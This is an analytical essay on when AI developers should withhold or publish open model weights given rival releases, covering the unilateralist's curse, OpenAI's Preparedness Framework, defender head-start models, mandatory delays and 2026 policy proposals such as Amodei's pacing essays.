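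The justification can be circular. Two developers may each have a finished model far more dangerous than anything public, and each may count the other's expected release as part of the baseline. Each then concludes that its own release adds no danger, so both publish, although neither could have justified releasing first.

A fixed baseline would stop the risk from continuing to climb. Suppose a regulator allows the risk to rise by up to 20 percent above today's level. Three successive increases of 5 percent would raise it by a total of 16 percent, which is within the limit, but a fourth would bring the total to 22 percent and exceed it.

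But a rule that ignored existing models altogether would also forbid releases that add no danger. If someone publishes the fourth model despite the limit, a fifth developer with an equally dangerous model would do no further harm by publishing it. Stopping that release would deprive users of a model that may be cheaper or easier to run, without making anyone safer.

This reply is a good defense of releasing models that are no more dangerous than those already public, but it doesn't justify releasing one that is 5 percent more dangerous. A developer could respect both points by publishing only if its model adds no risk or if the total risk stays below a fixed limit. It would still have to show that the model adds no risk, which is hard when the tests are imprecise.

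### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. Whether a model reaches the "High" level in biology depends on how much it adds to the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases can't make that level harder to reach. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk already posed by other companies' models above the same level.

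A separate clause deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

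OpenAI put it more briefly in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of these rules: "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

The clause is stricter than the claim that someone else will publish anyway, because OpenAI has to confirm that another developer's release has already happened. Two developers could not both invoke it just because each expected the other to release. The clause does less to limit how far safeguards can fall. If an unprotected open model is already available, almost any safeguards on a hosted model are more protective, and relaxing them adds little to what attackers can do. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless developer could lead all of them to relax their safeguards, even if each stayed slightly stricter than that developer.

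The clause probably gives OpenAI little room to publish dangerous weights of its own. OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users include monitoring use and restricting access to trusted users, and neither works once anyone can download the weights. If the careless rival had published weights too, OpenAI could hardly show that its own were better protected.

The framework's latest known version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, keeps the 2021 baseline for biology, and says it will keep using the older framework. It did so in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could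 not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may publish too much even if all of them care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each acts if it estimates that the action would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but the action goes ahead if even one agent is optimistic enough to take it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions.

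If the action's true value is V, and F is the cumulative distribution of the agents' errors, the probability that at least one of N agents wrongly takes a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose publishing a model has a true value of −1, and developers estimate that value with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would publish by mistake 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one developer does so is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten.

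These figures are probably too high for AI laboratories, because laboratories that rely on similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten made exactly the same error, the probability would fall back to 16 percent. Commercial motives would raise the probability, but the model leaves out everything a developer gains for itself.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that agents who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. Sharing data and reasoning is an obvious start, but people often still disagree afterwards, and the data itself may be dangerous.

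If developers can't communicate, each can require a higher estimated value before it publishes. In one of the paper's examples, the true values of possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and four agents do best if each acts only when it estimates an action's value to be above 1. With that threshold, the model worth −1 would be released about 9 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, while a model worth +1 would still be released 94 percent of the time.

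Developers can also decide as a group, for example by voting. If publication needed the support of at least six of the ten developers, the model worth −1 would be published only about 0.2 percent of the time. American microbiologists made a collective decision in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year.

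Obeying national law is a simpler form of deference, but it works badly for actions with effects abroad. The country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to permit it, so the curse then applies to governments. The same would happen with open weights, because people can download them from anywhere.

### Would rational developers fall for it?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse affects only agents who act on their own impression without considering what the others' inaction implies. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others have probably judged the model harmful, which gives the developer a reason to doubt its own favourable impression.

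But if every developer reasoned like this and stayed silent, none could learn anything from the others' silence, and each could trust its own impression again. Each developer with a favourable impression should therefore publish only some of the time. In the essay's example, 15 agents each have a 75 percent chance of judging correctly, and the action is equally likely to be good or bad. An agent with a favourable impression should act about 15 percent of the time. For a model that any of the 15 could publish, these inputs give the following results.

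| How the 15 developers decide | A bad model is published | A good model stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning therefore prevents more than half of the mistaken releases, but also some good ones. Adding more developers hardly changes the 43 percent, because each becomes more cautious. Voting does far better, since it uses all 15 impressions. Research cited in the essay found that firms bidding in federal auctions do allow for the winner's curse, so it is plausible that AI companies would take similar care. But those firms bear the losses from their own mistakes, and AI developers may not.

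This reasoning also weakens the argument that a developer may as well publish because someone else will. If someone else will publish, the developer's decision makes little difference. If the others have chosen not to, the developer should ask whether they have seen a danger that it missed. Having more rivals makes the decision less important, but it does not make publishing a better idea.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the case for conformity on historical grounds. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, but they concede that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a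 useful correction.

One of their examples is closer to publishing weights. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could undo the release.

### Which developer opens first?

If restraint breaks down, it may do so among the developers that are furthest behind. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model an AI race in which each team chooses between opening its model and keeping it closed. A team that opens its model gains outside contributions and a better reputation, but its competitors can use the model too. Each team wants to maximise its own position minus that of its best competitor, so it opens its model if doing so would improve its own position more than the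 best competitor's.

The following example uses invented numbers. Team A leads with 100 points, and every team would gain 4 points by opening.

| Team | Starting position | Gain from opening | Improvement in its best competitor's position | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 6 | Stay closed |
| B | 97 | 4 | 5 | Stay closed |
| C | 80 | 4 | 1 | Open |

A and B are close in capability, and each keeps its weights closed because releasing them would help the other more than itself. C releases its weights because A, the leader, has little to learn from them. C would release them even if they raised B by 5 points, from 97 to 102, because the best model C competes against would then improve by only 2 points, from A's 100 to B's 102.

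Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when all teams keep their models closed, a weaker team has the most reason to release its weights first. This fits the history of Meta's Llama models and of the Chinese laboratories. A release by a trailing team also does less damage to any mutual restraint, since its weights may lack the capabilities that the leaders are holding back.

The model is less useful for explaining what developers do when they expect others to release their weights. It assumes that a team gains as much from outside contributors whether or not other teams have released theirs, so another team's release can change a team's decision only by changing which competitor is best placed. In practice, outside programmers have less reason to improve an AI model when a better one is free. An expected rival release should therefore make releasing less attractive or make a team hurry to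 release first. The model doesn't include the timing of releases, so it can't show which of these would happen.

The model also leaves out harm. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress, which in this example would be highest if all three teams opened. They don't fit it to data either.

Developers might open weaker models more often even if they ignored their rivals. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a single developer, with no competitors, and a company that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The stronger the model, the more the developer tends to prefer keeping it closed, because a strong model earns enough from subscriptions and licences without outside improvements. So the fact that leading models are usually closed is weak evidence that their developers are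 reacting to each other.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Governments face the same problem as developers when they expect other countries to allow what they forbid. This problem came up in July 2026, after Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models. According to Anthropic, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

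On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

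The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that would go unnoticed in a closed one. They also warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". For protection, they favour testing and measures "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

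Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He rejected the accusation that it wanted to protect its own business. In his view, a ban on American companies would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where an attacker might use a capable model to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and deploy.

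The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggested. Both oppose a ban and want targeted measures against improper distillation, but they have different dangers in mind when they discuss defence. The Hugging Face break-in that same month supports the signatories, since the company needed an open model to analyse the attack. But a response team can act on the analysis of a cyberattack within hours, so the break-in is no guide to a biological attack, where the defenders might need a new vaccine.

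Their most important difference is over timing. If protective measures have to wait for demonstrated harm, they will come too late for the model that causes it, because nobody can withdraw its weights once they are released. Amodei's tests would come before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights.

But Amodei's proposal depends on what other countries do, as the signatories' warning about restrictions suggests. Amodei himself says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. If four of the ten developers in the earlier example worked in countries that required tests, and the tests stopped all four from publishing, the other six would still publish at a combined rate of 1.2 a year. The share of harm averted would rise from 15 to 23 percent, compared with 100 percent if the tests stopped all ten.

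## What could make waiting worth more again?

A developer can raise the value of waiting by testing faster, giving its rivals less help or holding back less of the model. Rules that apply to every developer could raise it much more, because no rival could then publish dangerous weights in the meantime. Most proposals from 2026 would achieve little because they miss the developers most likely to publish first.

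### What can a single developer change?

In the worked example, society gains only 0.07 from a six-month test if a rival's release is six months away on average. The table shows how four changes would affect that gain.

| Change | Term it affects | Gain without the change | Gain with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the test from six months to one | Length of the test, T | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Test before announcing, so that the rival stays two years away instead of six months | Rival hazard, λ | 0.07 | 1.33 |
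| Publish as soon as a rival does | Benefit lost after the rival's release | −0.36 | 0.07 |
| Hold back only the dangerous part of the model, which provides a tenth of the benefit | Benefit lost during the test | 0.07 | 1.08 |

If a rival is six months from releasing its model, a one-month test that catches only 17 percent of dangerous models is as valuable as a six-month test that catches all of them. Without a rival, the one-month test would have to catch 82 percent to be as valuable. A developer in a race should therefore start with the tests most likely to stop the release, and run as many as it can before training ends.

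The figure for testing before announcing assumes that an announcement makes rivals four times as fast. That number is a guess, although the Brown University copy of GPT-2 suggests that announcements do speed rivals up. But private testing doesn't show how the public will use a model, and defenders can't prepare for a model they don't know about.

A developer can also keep its weights ready and state in advance that it will publish them if a rival publishes comparable ones. The table assumes that the rival's weights give attackers everything the withheld model would, but ordinary users only four-fifths of the benefit. A developer that keeps to its original plan after the rival's release leaves society worse off than if it had published on the first day, because ordinary users go without the remaining fifth.

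Most of the improvement comes from publishing models that failed the test, so a mistaken comparison with the rival's model can do a lot of damage. Suppose the developer publishes a failed model because the rival's looks equally dangerous, but the rival's weights give attackers and ordinary users only four-fifths as much help as the developer's do. Publication then adds 8 units of harm and 2 of benefit. The developer should also respond only to an actual release, not an expected one, to avoid the circular reasoning described earlier.

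Stating the rule publicly could make the rival wait longer, because it would gain less by going first if the developer matched its release within days. In Qi's two-firm example, reducing the first mover's share from 55 to 51 percent delays the first release by about seven months. But if the rival wants free models to undercut a competitor's paid service, the rule could give it an extra reason to publish, since its release would bring out a second free model.

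Holding back only a model's dangerous capabilities would be the most attractive option if developers knew how. Thinking Machines is studying whether it can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge by filtering the training data or training the model further afterwards. It calls this an open research question. Anthropic points to modular training, which it has researched with AE Studio, as another promising approach. Both approaches would have to withstand attackers who retrain the model to restore the missing capabilities.

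The capabilities worth holding back are those that no open model has yet. Writing exploits from published Firefox fixes would not be one of them, because GLM-5.3 can already do it.

### How much of a head start can defenders get?

A developer can give a model to selected defenders first instead of withholding it from everyone. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this choice as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory decides how many weeks the defender will have the model to itself. The defender then races to patch software vulnerabilities before the attacker can exploit them.

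The defender has more to do than the attacker. It must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each player attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

Since nobody can measure those chances directly, Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from benchmark results and developers' own reports. It answered as five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer.

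Their estimates imply that a defender with Claude Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks on average to ship a patch. An attacker needs only 7 weeks to prepare an exploit with the same model, but about 12 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker would therefore finish first if both got Mythos Preview at once, while early access would let the defender finish first.

In the model, the best head start is 12 weeks with one vulnerability and 24 weeks with two. In the two-vulnerability case, the 24-week head start reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

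These durations are not recommendations, because they depend on the loss from delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not find in public data. They set it at 0.05 per week, where 1 is the weekly damage from an exploit when no user has installed a patch. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of their simulations, but these varied only the estimates from GPT-5.1. All five experts were the same AI model, so their estimates may share its mistakes.

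The most important omission for this question is competition between laboratories, which Landolt and colleagues leave to future work. In their game, the attacker can't get the new model or an equivalent until the laboratory releases it.

Commey provides a way to add the rival. If defenders deploy their protection at a rate of μ a year, attackers get comparable weights at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability that a typical defender deploys in time is

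μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5, which means deployment takes about 21 weeks on average. The table applies the formula to a head start of 168 days.

| Average time until comparable weights appear | Chance that a defender deploys in time | Same, with no limit on the head start | Same, with 168 days but deployment twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 100% | 90% |
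| 1 year | 57% | 71% | 78% |
| 6 months | 49% | 56% | 69% |
| 3 months | 37% | 38% | 55% |
| 1 month | 17% | 17% | 29% |

With a rival six months away, even an unlimited head start raises the chance only from 49 to 56 percent. Doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 69 percent. A developer that expects a rival soon should therefore focus on helping defenders install fixes instead of lengthening the head start. Mozilla, a well-staffed defender, used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

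Commey proves that the best head start shrinks towards zero as λ rises. But he counts the losses from the whole planned delay, even if a rival publishes before it ends. Suppose 168 days would be best without a rival, every day of delay causes the same loss, and each deployment made in time is worth the same. A developer committed to a fixed date should then cut the head start to about 93 days if a rival is six months away.

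A developer that will publish as soon as its rival does can still plan to wait the original 168 days. Until the rival publishes, each extra day of waiting has the same drawbacks and the same benefit to defenders as it would without a rival. A conditional release rule is therefore useful here too, although it doesn't help if attackers steal the weights without the developer noticing.

### Do mandatory delays backfire?

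Governments could instead make every developer wait. Qi compares four policies in the two-firm example, assuming that the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. Without regulation, Qi calculates that both firms release after 0.38 years. As explained earlier, the second firm would do better to wait for its own best date. The last column corrects this and a mistake in the analysis of mandatory delays.

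| Policy | First release in Qi's calculation (years) | Social welfare according to Qi | Corrected social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Binding commitments to wait | 2.40 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Tax on expected harm | 0.78 | 0.109 | 0.41 |
| No regulation | 0.38 | −0.587 | 0.06 |
| Mandatory delay of ten weeks | 0.38 | −1.144 | 0.06 |

A minimum standard remains the best policy, though the corrections roughly halve its benefit. The tax makes firms take account of the harm, but each still has a reason to release before the other. Binding commitments remove that reason, so they do almost as well as the standard, even though the firms choose the date that suits them best.

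Qi claims that mandatory delays make releases more dangerous. The policy requires each firm to announce that its model is finished, stop developing it and wait for a fixed period Δ before release. Qi argues that firms will announce exactly Δ earlier to keep their old release date, and so release a worse model.

The proof doesn't support this. A firm that announces at time a earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) × quality at a × market share.

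This is the firm's payoff without the policy multiplied by e^(−rΔ). The same factor applies whether the firm leads or follows, so it doesn't change which is better at any given announcement date. Qi's appendix divides by this factor and arrives at the original condition for the first release. But it concludes that firms announce earlier by Δ, although the condition implies that they announce on the date they would otherwise have released.

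A mandatory delay therefore leaves the model's quality unchanged and postpones the release by Δ. In Qi's own figures, where unregulated release does more harm than good, a ten-week delay would slightly improve welfare, from −0.587 to −0.576. With the corrected figures, the delay would barely change welfare.

Qi says that delays backfire only if development stops during the wait, competition is intense and firms get the advantage of being first when they announce. The last condition gives firms some reason to hurry, because the delay then postpones their other income but not the reward for being first. But even if the whole reward came on the day of the announcement, a ten-week delay would bring that announcement forward by only about two days.

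If a delay covers only one of the two firms, the other could see the announcement and release its own model before the waiting period ends. If several firms are outside the rule, they would still race each other while the firm that has to wait falls behind.

Qi also argues that delays destroy option value when progress is uncertain, because a firm can't improve its model or withdraw it after the announcement. For finished weights, stopping development is reasonable, since the tests should cover the weights the firm will publish. The ban on withdrawal makes the wait useless. If a bad test result can stop the release, the developer can use a mandatory wait to test the weights and act on what it learns.

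A useful minimum standard for open weights would have to limit risk. Qi's standard only has to keep out models that aren't good enough, because Qi assumes that better models do less harm. But a more capable open-weight model can be more dangerous, even if its developer has tested it thoroughly.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours such a limit, which outside assessors would enforce. In its example, a company may create an existential risk of less than 1 percent per month. The project warns that the system would need more preparation than simpler rules and might be hard to run competently. A monthly limit also suits hosted models better than published weights. A company can shut down a hosted model when the risk becomes too high, but published weights remain a risk in every later month. A limit on weights would have to count all of that future risk at the time of release.

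Developers already do some of the work that a standard would require. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers test their models, publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them. These steps are a minimum standard only if a bad result can block the release.

Binding commitments are harder to arrange for weights than Qi's ranking suggests. Everyone would notice if a developer broke its promise and published early, but no punishment could bring the weights back. A developer may also abandon a commitment when its rivals make none. Qi cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other laboratories carried on.

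*Coordinated Pausing* describes several ways to avoid that problem. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, or pause because the law requires it. They could also share an auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. With a shared auditor, developers also wouldn't have to guess what a rival's silence means.

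### Which developers would the 2026 proposals cover?

A standard raises the value of waiting most when it covers every rival. Suppose rivals would publish comparable weights at a total rate of 2 a year. Suppose also that the developer runs its six-month test, and that a standard stops the rivals it covers from publishing dangerous weights but doesn't slow their safe ones.

| Share of rival releases that the standard covers | Dangerous rival releases per year, if the model is dangerous | Society's gain from the developer's test |
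|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| All | 0 | 5.2 |

Rules that cover half of the rivals achieve only about an eighth of what full coverage would. Covering the last tenth adds 2.2, because a single developer outside the rules can end the wait for everyone by releasing its own weights.

American laboratories have the most capable closed models, so they could publish the most dangerous weights first, but they have large hosted businesses to protect. Chinese companies are more likely to be first to publish weights that match those models, since they developed nearly all of the recent leading open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American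 ones. An American rule would therefore not cover many of the developers that matter most.

#### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading American laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories. According to Fortune (2026), the letter warns that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI progress and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

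The letter responds to the problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, in which laboratory leaders think progress may have to slow but none can slow down alone without falling behind. However, the letter concerns the use of AI to develop more AI, so a laboratory could follow a speed limit on development and still publish the finished weights of every model it had already trained.

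Pacing could even make withholding weights less valuable. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic would prefer a version that slows the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", including developers of open weights. If open developers were six months behind and continued at full speed while the leaders slowed to half speed, the gap would close within a year. Comparable open weights would then appear sooner after each new closed model, so withholding its weights would prevent less harm.

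Open developers would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. Society might also benefit from dangerous capabilities arriving later, whoever publishes them. But these benefits of slower development don't give a developer with finished weights more time to test them. Amodei also supports testing open models as they approach the frontier, which would be more useful for this purpose.

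#### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The governments of those countries would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries.

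The evaluators could help with decisions about weights even before anyone agreed on a limit. They could confirm that a developer had finished its tests and was withholding a model for safety reasons, not commercial ones. That would make the developer's restraint visible to rivals willing to follow its example. But it would not bind a laboratory that refused to admit the evaluators.

Coordination between companies also faces legal obstacles. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms would need government support, and he thinks regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that such rules would protect established companies from new competitors, and notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention open-source models.

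That omission matters because an open developer outside the agreement could publish what its members had agreed to hold back. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, but these would affect only models that Chinese companies have yet to train.

Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the proposal's five central elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of other laws. A law would bind unwilling American companies, but a foreign laboratory could still publish weights that Americans can download.

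#### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

This would bind the American laboratories that accepted the bargain, but no Chinese ones. It would also make open releases more frequent, which raises λ for every other developer. Earlier release does little harm if the weights pass a good evaluation, but if the evaluation misses a danger, the schedule would spread it sooner.

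A published schedule could reduce the race among its members if it also barred them from releasing weights early. A laboratory would then have no reason to skip a test to get ahead of another member. As proposed, the schedule commits laboratories to release weights but doesn't clearly stop them from releasing them early. Evaluation results must also be able to override the release date, because otherwise a laboratory would have to publish the weights regardless of what it found.

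The cooperation might raise the value of waiting more than the schedule would. If laboratories shared information about distillation, comparable weights would probably take longer to appear. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose their developers' secrets.

#### Talks between the United States and China

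Axios reported in September 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Unlike the other proposals, the dialogue could involve the authorities in both countries that have power over the leading open developers, but it would restrict releases only if it produced a rule.

The reactions to Amodei's essay show how difficult that would be. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

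A narrower agreement may have a better chance. Anthropic argues that limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it would also be in China's interest. If both governments required tests for biological weapons risk before any sufficiently capable model's weights were published, their developers could still compete on everything else. Each government would soon find out if a developer on the other side published without permission, but by then it would be too late to withdraw the weights. The agreement would therefore need inspectors or shared test results before release, and both governments would have to reveal some information about their most advanced models to outsiders.
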